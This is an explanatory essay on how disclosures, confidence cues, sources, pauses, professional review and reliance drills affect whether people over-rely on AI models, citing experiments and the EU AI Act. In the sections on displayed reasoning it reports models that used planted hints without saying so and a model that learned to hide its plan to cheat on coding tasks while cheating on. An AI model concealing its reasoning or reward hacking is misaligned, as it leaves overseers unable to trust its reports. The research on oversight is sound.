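Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and users follow 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. A change that makes users warier of every answer might lower both rates by ten percentage points. They would then follow five fewer wrong answers but reject 95 more right ones. Another change might lower only the rate for wrong answers, from 80% to 60%. Users would then follow ten fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones. Only the second kind of change improves discrimination, the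 ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. To improve discrimination, a developer must give users information that differs between right and wrong answers, or get them to look for it.

### Warnings that appear on every answer

Most assistants display a permanent notice that they can make mistakes. Because the same notice appears under right and wrong answers, it can't help users tell them apart. At best it reminds people to think harder or to check.

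Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a reminder of this kind. They gave 400 people two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and asked them to estimate from photographs how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question before and after reading advice from GPT-4o, which was sometimes bad. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it, because the assistant might not know the full context.

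On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder followed less of the bad advice without ignoring more of the good. On the jars, the reminder only made people give the advice less weight. This is probably because a logic question contains everything a person needs to find the flaw in bad advice, whereas nobody can count chickpeas hidden in the middle of a jar. The woman with the blood pressure tablets is more like the people judging the jar, because she can't see everything she would need to check the advice.

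Even the result on the logic questions is modest. The reminder didn't significantly raise people's final scores, and each participant saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people might learn to ignore it, as hospital staff do with alarms that go off too often. McVerry reports that in Liao and Sundar's experiment with false health answers, a small warning icon on its own did not lower people's trust.

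Microsoft's Vorvoreanu, in *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, calls these notices "warning stickers" and thinks people have learned from them that AI content may be incorrect, but not that it may be incomplete. An assistant might correctly tell the woman that most people can take the painkiller with her tablets. If she has kidney disease and the answer omits that exception, she could check it for mistakes and find none.

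### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a more basic notice. Since 2 August 2026, providers of AI systems that interact directly with people have had to design them to make clear, by the first interaction at the latest, that the user is dealing with an AI. This duty doesn't apply where that is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. Article 50 also requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect, though a 2026 amendment gave providers of existing systems extra time to do so.

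The notice required by Article 50 of the EU AI Act helps people who don't realise they are talking to an AI. Someone typing into a pharmacy's chat window might think a pharmacist is replying, and defer to the answer because a pharmacist has a licence to lose. But people who open ChatGPT already know it is an AI, so the notice doesn't help them judge a particular answer. If an assistant is right about 95% of drug questions, the chance that a particular answer is right is 95% both before and after the user reads the notice. Article 50 doesn't require the provider to tell users the error rate, say how sure the assistant is, or link to a source. The Act's rules on human oversight, in Article 14, apply only to high-risk systems.

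### Saying how sure the assistant is

Users would benefit much more from an assistant that sounded unsure when it was likely to be wrong. Models have some of the information they need to do this, because the probabilities they assign to possible answers are often a fair guide to which are right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of this information reaches users.

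One study measured a model's confidence by the probability the model assigned to its own answer. Given one right answer and one wrong answer chosen at random, the models were more confident in the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. People who read the models' ordinary explanations rated the right answer as more likely to be correct only about 60% of the time, where guessing would have given 50%.

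People did better when the wording of an explanation matched the model's confidence. The researchers had the models begin explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and afterwards picked out the cases where the wording matched. No participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence, so the result is promising but has not yet been tested in a working product.

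Matching the wording to the model's confidence told participants which answers were doubtful, but it did not raise their scores on the multiple-choice questions, where they also gave their own answers. They mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

People outside an experiment can check another source when an assistant is unsure. Suppose the traveller's assistant says it is sure of 80 refund answers in every 100, one of which is wrong, and unsure of the other 20, four of which are wrong. As before, he would lose $200 by acting on a wrong answer, and he can spend $3 worth of time reading the fare conditions, with an 80% chance of catching an error. A check saves him $2 on average when the assistant is sure, which is less than his time is worth, and $32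 when it is unsure. Over 100 questions, checking only the unsure answers leaves him $580 better off than checking none, while checking them all leaves him $500 better off.

Giving confidence as a percentage is more precise, but people don't always use it well. In an experiment in *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors diagnosed fictional patients with help from a simulated assistant, which accurately stated the percentage chance that each of its diagnoses was right. When their trust in the assistant was high, the doctors still switched to 26% of the wrong diagnoses they had initially disagreed with, compared with 8% when their trust was lower.

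How much people rely on an assistant also depends on the subject and on how competent the assistant seems. In *Rel-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found that people relied 10% more on language models when a question involved calculation, and 30% more on models they perceived as more competent. A phrase such as "fairly sure" may therefore lead people to check a medical answer but not a sum, even if both are equally likely to be wrong. A developer would have to observe what users do after reading the phrase, as well as compare the phrase with the model's accuracy.

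Ibrahim and colleagues note that researchers also still lack a reliable way to calculate a language model's confidence in a long answer. Bo and colleagues tried highlighting the words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability. On the logic questions, people followed bad advice less often, but the highlighting did not significantly improve their ability to tell good advice from bad, and it lowered their opinion of the advice. One problem is that a word can have a low probability even when the model gives the claim a high one. If "safe", "fine" and "harmless" would all fit the sentence, the model may split the probability among them, leaving each word with a low probability even though they all express the same claim.

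### Explanations and sources

An explanation could in principle expose a wrong answer if the reader notices a false step, and sources could if the reader opens them and finds that they don't support the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in an experiment with 308 people. A fictional assistant called Theta helped each participant answer eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants didn't know that half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

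| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible. Explanations raised agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

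An assistant that is usually right may do better to give explanations as well as sources. Theta was wrong half the time, far more often than most assistants. If people behaved the same way with an assistant that gave 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, adding explanations to the sources would lead them to accept about 62 more right answers and only about four more wrong ones. Leaving out the explanations would then make sense only if following a wrong answer did at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of drug interactions, but probably not of travel tips.

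Most participants benefited little from the sources because they didn't open them. Of the 308 people, 189 never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, even people who clicked usually followed it, but they gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Some of this difference may be because careful people click more.

The links in this experiment were also unusually good. Kim and colleagues checked that they all led to real and relevant pages, whereas the EBU's journalists found serious sourcing problems in many news answers. Poor links could do harm, because people may take the presence of links as a good sign. Several participants said that answers with sources seemed more credible, and average confidence after a wrong answer was 5.4 out of 7 with sources, compared with 4.9 with no additions. Vorvoreanu adds that numbered citations look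 like those in a research paper, which may make people less inclined to check them.

### Visible contradictions

Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

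Some readers clearly noticed the contradiction, but seven in ten still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The evidence is also thin because it comes from only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether a careless slip in an explanation would lead people to reject a right answer.

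Kim and colleagues suggest that assistants could highlight such contradictions. Software could also ask the model the same question several times and show the user when the answers disagree. But training a model to write consistently without also making it more accurate would be a mistake. Theta's explanation would have been just as wrong but more persuasive if it had left out the population figures.

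Users can look for contradictions themselves by asking follow-up questions, but this doesn't seem to help much. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then had them try again with prompts such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer" and "I think you are wrong. Try again". Participants kept their original answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight. Opening a source was more useful. One participant asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with every square. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size, which the participant discovered only after looking at the sources.

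### Displayed reasoning

Many assistants now show their reasoning, or a summary of it, before they answer. This text is not necessarily a record of how the assistant reached its conclusion, though people may take it as one. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes plausibility (how sensible an explanation seems to people) from faithfulness (how well it reflects the process that produced the answer). A plausible but unfaithful explanation can give people confidence in an answer for reasons that played no part in producing it.

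Suppose the woman asks a leading question about her two drugs, and the assistant says yes mainly because of how she phrased it. Its displayed reasoning might cover only how the body breaks down the drugs. Every sentence could be true, but the main cause of the answer would be missing. In 2025, Anthropic reported similar omissions in tests where its researchers planted hints in the questions. Reasoning models often used a hint to choose an answer without mentioning it in their displayed reasoning.

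Displayed reasoning can still be useful as an argument. If it contains a sum, the traveller can check the sum, whether or not the model arrived at its answer that way. A pharmacist could spot a false claim about how the kidneys handle a drug. The woman probably couldn't, so for her the reasoning mainly makes the reply longer. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, the long explanations that raised people's confidence helped them tell right answers from wrong ones no better than a single sentence stating the model's confidence level.

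### When disclosure changes the answer

Nguyen objects to disclosure on different grounds in *Transparency Is Surveillance*. He begins with O'Neill's claim that demands for transparency lead people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. He thinks the effect on honest experts may be worse. Non-experts often can't follow their reasons, so experts who have to justify every decision to the public may make only those it will understand. Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption, but he thinks it also stops experts from using all of their skill.

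For example, an experienced pharmacist might advise an elderly customer against a combination of drugs because of a pattern she has noticed over the years. If her employer allows only advice that a leaflet supports, she can't give this warning.

Training can have similar effects on an assistant, although the argument doesn't apply directly because an assistant doesn't feel watched. If developers reward a model for reasoning that readers find convincing, it will learn to write convincing reasoning, whether or not that reasoning determines its answers. In 2025 OpenAI reported penalising a model for openly planning to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and kept cheating, which is close to what O'Neill feared.

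Nguyen's own worry would apply if a developer allowed an assistant to say only what it could support with a public web page. The assistant might withhold a correct warning about a rare drug combination because nobody had published a page about it. The rule might still be worth having for drug questions because it would also prevent many fabrications, but that benefit would have to outweigh the loss of good answers.

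The objection applies less to disclosures that don't involve reasons. For example, a developer can publish the error rate for questions about painkillers without asking the model to justify its answers. The objection also applies less to disclosures among experts, because a pharmacist who audits an assistant can understand reasoning that most customers could not follow.

### Pauses, and explanations that depend on trust

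Interface designers can also try to make people think harder without telling them anything new. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) introduced this approach to research on AI advice by adapting "cognitive forcing" from medicine, where it means interrupting a quick judgement so that the doctor considers it more carefully. Some participants had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A developer that depends on satisfied customers therefore has a reason not to use them.

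Later experiments suggest that such interruptions need careful timing. Bo and colleagues had GPT-4o argue for an answer without stating it, so people had to work it out. Participants resisted more of the bad advice, but they took significantly longer and did not become significantly better at telling good advice from bad. Srinivasan and Thomason made people wait ten seconds before deciding, only when they reported high trust in the assistant. The delay reduced overreliance and improved their decisions.

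Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds when trust was low, although the assistant wasn't doing any extra work. They hoped the message would make people take good advice more seriously, but it had little effect. Even if it had worked, Zanotti's objection to winning trust with features unrelated to accuracy would have applied.

The main idea was to vary the explanation according to the user's trust. Each participant made 30 decisions. For each one, they answered, saw the assistant's advice, answered again, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust from 0 to 10. If trust was below 5, the assistant added an explanation supporting its next answer. If trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation, which gave reasons its next answer might be wrong. In one experiment, 60 people answered school science questions with help from the language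 model Llama 3.1. The table covers cases where participants initially disagreed with the model.

| | No added explanation | Explanation adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected right answers when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Followed wrong answers when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decisions that were correct, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |

People's decisions also became more accurate, so the explanations did more than make people generally warier or more compliant. Timing mattered too, because in the experiments with a simulated assistant, doctors who saw supporting explanations every time made less accurate decisions than those who saw none.

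The method would be difficult to use in an ordinary assistant. The experiments had only 20 or 30 people in each group. Participants learned the correct answer after every decision, which people at home rarely do, and reported their trust each time. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from how people had interacted with the assistant, their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with reported trust.

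Responding to a user's trust without considering whether the assistant deserves it is also risky. If someone distrusts an assistant because it has been wrong several times, a supporting explanation may persuade her to follow its advice again. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using their method to manipulate people. A company could easily do so by keeping the supporting explanations, which make people follow its product's advice more, and dropping the counter-explanations.

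The model's confidence may be a safer guide to which explanation to show. Ibrahim and colleagues describe systems that explain the alternatives when confidence is low and only the preferred answer when it is high. The woman would read the case against the painkiller when the assistant was more likely to be wrong, however much she trusted it. How well this works would depend on how closely the model's confidence tracks its accuracy.

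### Separate verification tools

Liao and Sundar also tested a more direct aid, a verification button that let people see whether evidence supported the AI's response. Besides the group that saw only a warning icon, one group had to click the button before continuing, one could choose whether to click it, and one had no means of verification. Those who clicked trusted the AI less and were less likely to accept its false claims. Nearly half of the people who had the option used it.

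By comparison, people in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source only about a quarter of the time when they had one. A button that leads straight to the evidence may take less effort than searching three web pages. But people who think they are testing a new health assistant may also be more willing to try its features than someone who is asking about their own sore back.

The experiment doesn't show whether verification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. All of the AI's answers were false, so any loss of trust was an improvement. Liao and Sundar would need to include right answers to find out whether people regain confidence when the tool confirms one, or whether checking simply makes them suspicious. People who chose to click may also have been more sceptical from the start.

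How much a verification tool helps would depend on its accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, five of them wrong, and the tool flags four of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones. A flagged answer would then have a 29% chance of being wrong, and an unflagged one about a 1% chance. That is much more informative than the user's own doubt. Most flagged answers are still right, though, so the woman should respond to a flag by phoning a pharmacist rather than assuming the opposite is true.

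The tool also needs a source of information other than the model that wrote the answer. If the same model rechecks the answer, it may repeat the mistake, and the woman will then be more confident in the wrong answer than if she had never clicked. A tool that compares the answer with the official leaflets for both drugs is more likely to catch the error, provided it also shows her the relevant passage.

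## Can a person go on overseeing a system they have come to trust?

With a verification tool, the person who asked the question still does the checking. Many organisations have a member of staff do it instead. A clinician reads an assistant's draft reply before it goes to a patient, a caseworker reads its assessment of a benefit claim, and a programmer reads its code. These reviewers know more than most users, and looking for mistakes is part of their job. But they work with the same assistant every day, and most of what they read is right.

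### Why review gets worse as the assistant gets better

Suppose a health service has a pharmacist read an AI assistant's replies about medicines before patients see them. She reads 50 a day and spends three minutes on each.

| Share of replies that are wrong | How often she meets an error | Reading time per error |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Two or three times a day | 1 hour |
| 1% | Once every two days | 5 hours |
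| 0.1% | Once every 20 days | 50 hours |

If 1% of the assistant's replies contain errors, a reviewer could approve all of them unread and still be right 99% of the time. On most days, nobody could tell her approvals from those of a colleague who had read every reply in full. If their manager measures replies per hour, the slower colleague will look like the worse employee.

Rare errors are also harder to see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a tool in pictures of jumbled objects. When half of the pictures contained one, people missed 7% of the tools, but when only 1% did, they missed 30%. Reading a paragraph about drugs is a different task, so the figures may not apply, but the pharmacist is also looking for something that is almost never there. After some months she may also stop questioning the replies, as Nguyen's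 climbers stop thinking about the rope. Climbers train to reach that point, but a reviewer's job is to keep questioning.

Less careful checking can cancel out improvements in the assistant. Suppose the assistant's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, but the pharmacist, who used to catch 90% of the errors, now catches half. In 1,000 replies, five errors reached patients before the improvement (10% of 50), and five still do (50% of 10). A service that published only the assistant's error rate would then report a fivefold improvement, although just as many errors reached patients. The catch rates are invented, and the pharmacist's might fall by less.

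### Trials with professional reviewers

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, including one's own. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest estimate from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

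Long experience helped, but even the best readers were wrong more often than right when the system misled them. The system was simulated, though, and it was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. And because every group saw the ten correct suggestions, the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the trust those suggestions built.

Training doesn't seem to remove the bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of doctors trained in using AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and they worked through six fictitious cases with the option of consulting ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers inserted clinically significant errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for one group. About 70%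 of the doctors in each group consulted it, and those who received flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial couldn't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

A 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a remedy on 72 doctors with training in AI. Each doctor assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations available, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. The remedy combined a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks with an accuracy rating for each case, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was calculated from the ratings of three models from different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95%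 confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That result is encouraging for something so easy to add, but the researchers gave both cues to the same people, so it is unclear which one worked. Using planted errors may also have made the traffic light look more reliable than it is, because mistakes ChatGPT had not made itself may have been easy for other models to detect. When a model makes a mistake because of a gap in the text all the models learned from, the light could well be green despite the error.

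Some evidence from real clinics points the other way. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists who had help from a chatbot called PreA before seeing patients with specialists who did not. If the first group had been copying PreA's assessments, their clinical notes should have looked different from the second group's. The researchers could barely tell the two sets of notes apart, and they found no significant differences in diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence that the specialists reviewed PreA's assessments well, because a doctor who ignored the chatbot would also have written ordinary notes, and the comparison doesn't show what doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

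*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people also defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to corroborate. This is a problem for anyone reviewing long output. The pharmacist can compare a dose with a leaflet in a minute. A caseworker can't find out what a four-page summary of a claimant's file left out without reading the file, which is the work the assistant was bought to save her.

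### When the reviewer makes the result worse

A reviewer who misses some errors is better than no reviewer only if she fixes more answers than she spoils. Suppose 1,000 replies contain ten errors and the pharmacist corrects five of them. If she also makes more than five of the 990 right replies wrong, about 0.5%, the service will send out more wrong answers than it would have without her. The more accurate the assistant, the fewer right replies she can spoil before her review adds errors overall.

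Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, found signs of this problem across many tasks. They pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone, and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by roughly 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by roughly 0.23 standard deviations.

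The average combines two very different results. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination outperformed both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same set of experiments, on which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
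| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesise that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. Someone who is bad at spotting fake reviews, for example, would also be bad at spotting the AI's mistakes about them. If so, people who check the assistant's answers add most while it is still worse at the task than they are. An organisation that keeps these checks unchanged as the assistant improves could eventually be paying for worse results.

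Vaccaro and colleagues are careful not to overgeneralize this finding. The results varied greatly between experiments, and in tasks where people created something, such as text or images, people and AI together tended to do better than either alone, though the difference was not significant. Nearly all the experiments left the final decision to a person, and only three divided the task so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. The experiments also ended before most professionals had used a conversational assistant. An employer has to know in advance whether the person or the AI is better, whereas the researchers could tell from the results. Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference on average, which may be the most uncomfortable finding for designers.

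Later trials with language models only partly fit this pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases and let some use a language model alongside their usual resources. Access to the model did not significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who had only their usual resources. Written cases favour the model because somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 simulation study, cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance, and other recent work suggesting larger gains when doctors also receive training in AI. It also reports a sign of overreliance in its own results.

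Accuracy is only one reason to keep a person in charge. A claimant who is refused a benefit may also want somebody to listen to her objection and answer for the decision. But an organisation that employs reviewers for that reason shouldn't also count them as a safety measure unless it has evidence that they catch errors.

### Whether reviewers lose the skill they need

Lange argues that people should keep their own reasons available, which assumes that they still have some. A reviewer who hasn't worked out a drug interaction on her own in two years may have fewer reasons of her own than she thinks.

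The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI detector marks suspicious spots on the screen and doesn't answer questions, but the doctor's role resembles a reviewer's. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a detector at the end of 2021. Afterwards, the date of the examination determined whether the detector was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

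Before they began using the AI detector, the 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, with the detector switched off, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. With the detector on, the rate was 25.3%, still lower than before they used AI, though that difference could have been due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues note that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing doctors who had it with doctors it had already made worse at working without it.

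The objections are substantial. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London says that this workload could explain the drop, since busier doctors have less time and get tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of practice could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that the doctors may only have changed their habits. The patients differed between the periods too, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, as one would expect if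 those rates had been partly luck. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before.

A longer study suggests the opposite. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) describes 53 doctors who performed 4,712 colonoscopies over three years, some with AI and some without. Without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve, and the others showed no significant change. This study was not randomised either. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's group says it found no evidence of deskilling and suggests that the doctors may have learned from the AI, but concedes that this is difficult to separate from other effects because the same doctors worked both ways throughout. Replying to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and two co-authors called their work hypothesis-generating, which seems about right. The Polish study is a reason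 to run a randomised trial, but it doesn't yet justify telling hospitals that AI makes doctors worse.

Experiments on learning are better controlled, but they test whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly 1,000 Turkish secondary school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students with only their books, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints and withheld the answers raised practice scores even more and largely avoided the drop in exam scores.

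Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers complete tasks with a software library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz about the library afterwards, those who used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is what a reviewer of AI-written code has to do. The assistant did not make people significantly faster, though some who asked it for explanations learned well. The sample was small and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the experiment is weak evidence of effects over a career. The worry for oversight is that future reviewers who have always worked with an assistant might never learn to find faults in its code, even if experienced programmers keep that skill while using one every day.

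### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness is a modest requirement. The 44 doctors in the ChatGPT trial had taken 20 hours of AI training, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, found that the draft Act required overseers to be competent and to have authority but did not specify which qualifications they need. He thought that inferring a duty to test whether oversight works would be reading too much into the draft. A health service could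 therefore train its pharmacist, give her a button to reject replies, and never find out how many errors she misses. During the drafting, the European Parliament also wanted to add that people should not intervene where this would make the system perform worse. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that intervening can have this effect, but a reviewer can hardly know whether it will for a particular reply.

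Most uses of assistants fall outside Article 14 because it covers only high-risk systems. These would normally include a system that helps a public authority decide who qualifies for benefits, but not a coding assistant or a general assistant that someone asks at home about painkillers. Even for high-risk systems, the duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as deciding on benefits, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

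### Green's critique and institutionalised distrust

In 2022 Ben Green surveyed policies that require human oversight of algorithms and concluded, according to Laux, that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They sometimes follow algorithms too readily and sometimes reject them too readily, and they are poor at judging whether a particular prediction is accurate. Requiring human oversight can then create a false sense of security, because an agency can point to its reviewer when asked whether the system is safe.

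Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, a public body should have to justify its use in a written report, with evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. If no such evidence exists, the body should run experiments with people and the algorithm together to produce it. For the pharmacist, this would mean testing her on replies with known errors before the service opened, and comparing the results with those of the assistant alone.

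Laux accepts much of this and asks how to design institutions around overseers who will sometimes fail. He draws on the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that citizens can trust a democracy because it is built on distrust. Elections, courts and limited terms of office guard against incompetent or corrupt officials. From this argument Laux derives six principles for overseeing AI: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He wrote them mainly for public bodies.

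He separates two reasons overseers fail, which need different remedies. Some lack the competence to spot a wrong answer. Others have bad incentives, such as too little time, boredom, or a wish to please their employer. Training might help a pharmacist who doesn't know about a rare interaction, but it won't help one whose manager expects a reply every 30 seconds.

Institutional distrust calls for collective decisions, which help most when the overseers make different mistakes. Article 14 requires two people to confirm an identification made by certain biometric systems. If two pharmacists each caught 60% of errors independently, together they would catch 84%. But if both trust the assistant for the same reasons, they will tend to miss the same errors. Each may also read less carefully because the other is reading too. Laux suggests choosing overseers with different experience, which should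 make their mistakes less alike. He also warns that the principles can conflict. For example, replacing overseers regularly makes them harder to capture, but it also removes people just as they have become good at the job.

I think his account adds to Green's more than it rebuts it, because a service that distrusts its reviewers still needs a way to tell when they have stopped paying attention.

### Reliance drills and seeded errors

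In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues propose reliance drills, exercises that test whether someone can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice. They describe how an organisation such as a hospital could run one.

In the pharmacist's case, a colleague would take a reply already known to be right and change one important fact, perhaps the maximum daily dose. The altered reply goes into her queue looking like all the others. Software has to stop it from reaching a patient even if she approves it, so that the test can't harm anyone. As soon as she decides, the software shows her that the reply was a test and whether she passed.

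If 2% of her 50 replies are seeded in this way, she sees one planted error a day and a real one every two days. She now has a reason to read every reply, and she gets the prompt feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. The service can also estimate how many real errors she misses, which it could not otherwise know. Suppose that over 20 working days she catches 14 of the 20 planted errors and seven real ones. If she is equally good at finding both kinds, she catches about 70% of each, so there were probably around ten real errors and three reached patients. With only 20 tests, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, so the service would have to combine results from several months or several reviewers before drawing conclusions about anyone.

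The estimate also depends on the planted errors resembling real ones. A colleague will naturally think of planting a wrong dose, which is easy to insert and fairly easy to spot. But the assistant's worst errors may be omissions, such as failing to ask about kidney disease, and a reviewer who has learned to check numbers could score well in every drill and still miss omissions. The best errors to plant are probably ones the assistant has made. The service would also have to count the correct replies she rejects, to find out whether the drills merely make her suspicious.

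Hunter and colleagues propose drills but do not test them, and it remains to be shown that drills improve the review of an assistant's answers or that any improvement lasts. One reason for doubt is that even with one seed a day, about 97% of what the pharmacist reads is right, which may still be too few errors to hold her attention. Raising the share of flawed replies to 10% would take four or five seeds a day, and she would spend more of her time on replies that no patient is waiting for.

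### Judging first, taking turns, and practising without the assistant

The order in which a reviewer sees things also matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports research in which clinicians who saw an AI's suggestion before forming their own judgement were noticeably more likely to defer to it, especially when it came with an explanation. So the pharmacist could read the patient's question and write down her own judgement before opening the draft.

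This uses up most of the time the assistant was supposed to save, so a service would probably require it only for dangerous drugs, or for one reply in ten. It works for a verdict on two tablets, but not for 500 lines of code, which a programmer would have to write herself. When the pharmacist and the assistant disagree, her answer shouldn't automatically win, because the assistant may be more accurate. She should check both answers against the leaflet or with a colleague.

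Rotation is simpler. The pharmacist might review the assistant's replies in the morning and answer patients herself in the afternoon, so she spends fewer hours looking for rare errors and keeps doing the work she is supposed to judge. Laux's case for periodical mandates is about protecting auditors from capture, so it doesn't show that rotation keeps a tired reader alert. Nobody yet knows how long a shift should be for someone reading an assistant's replies.

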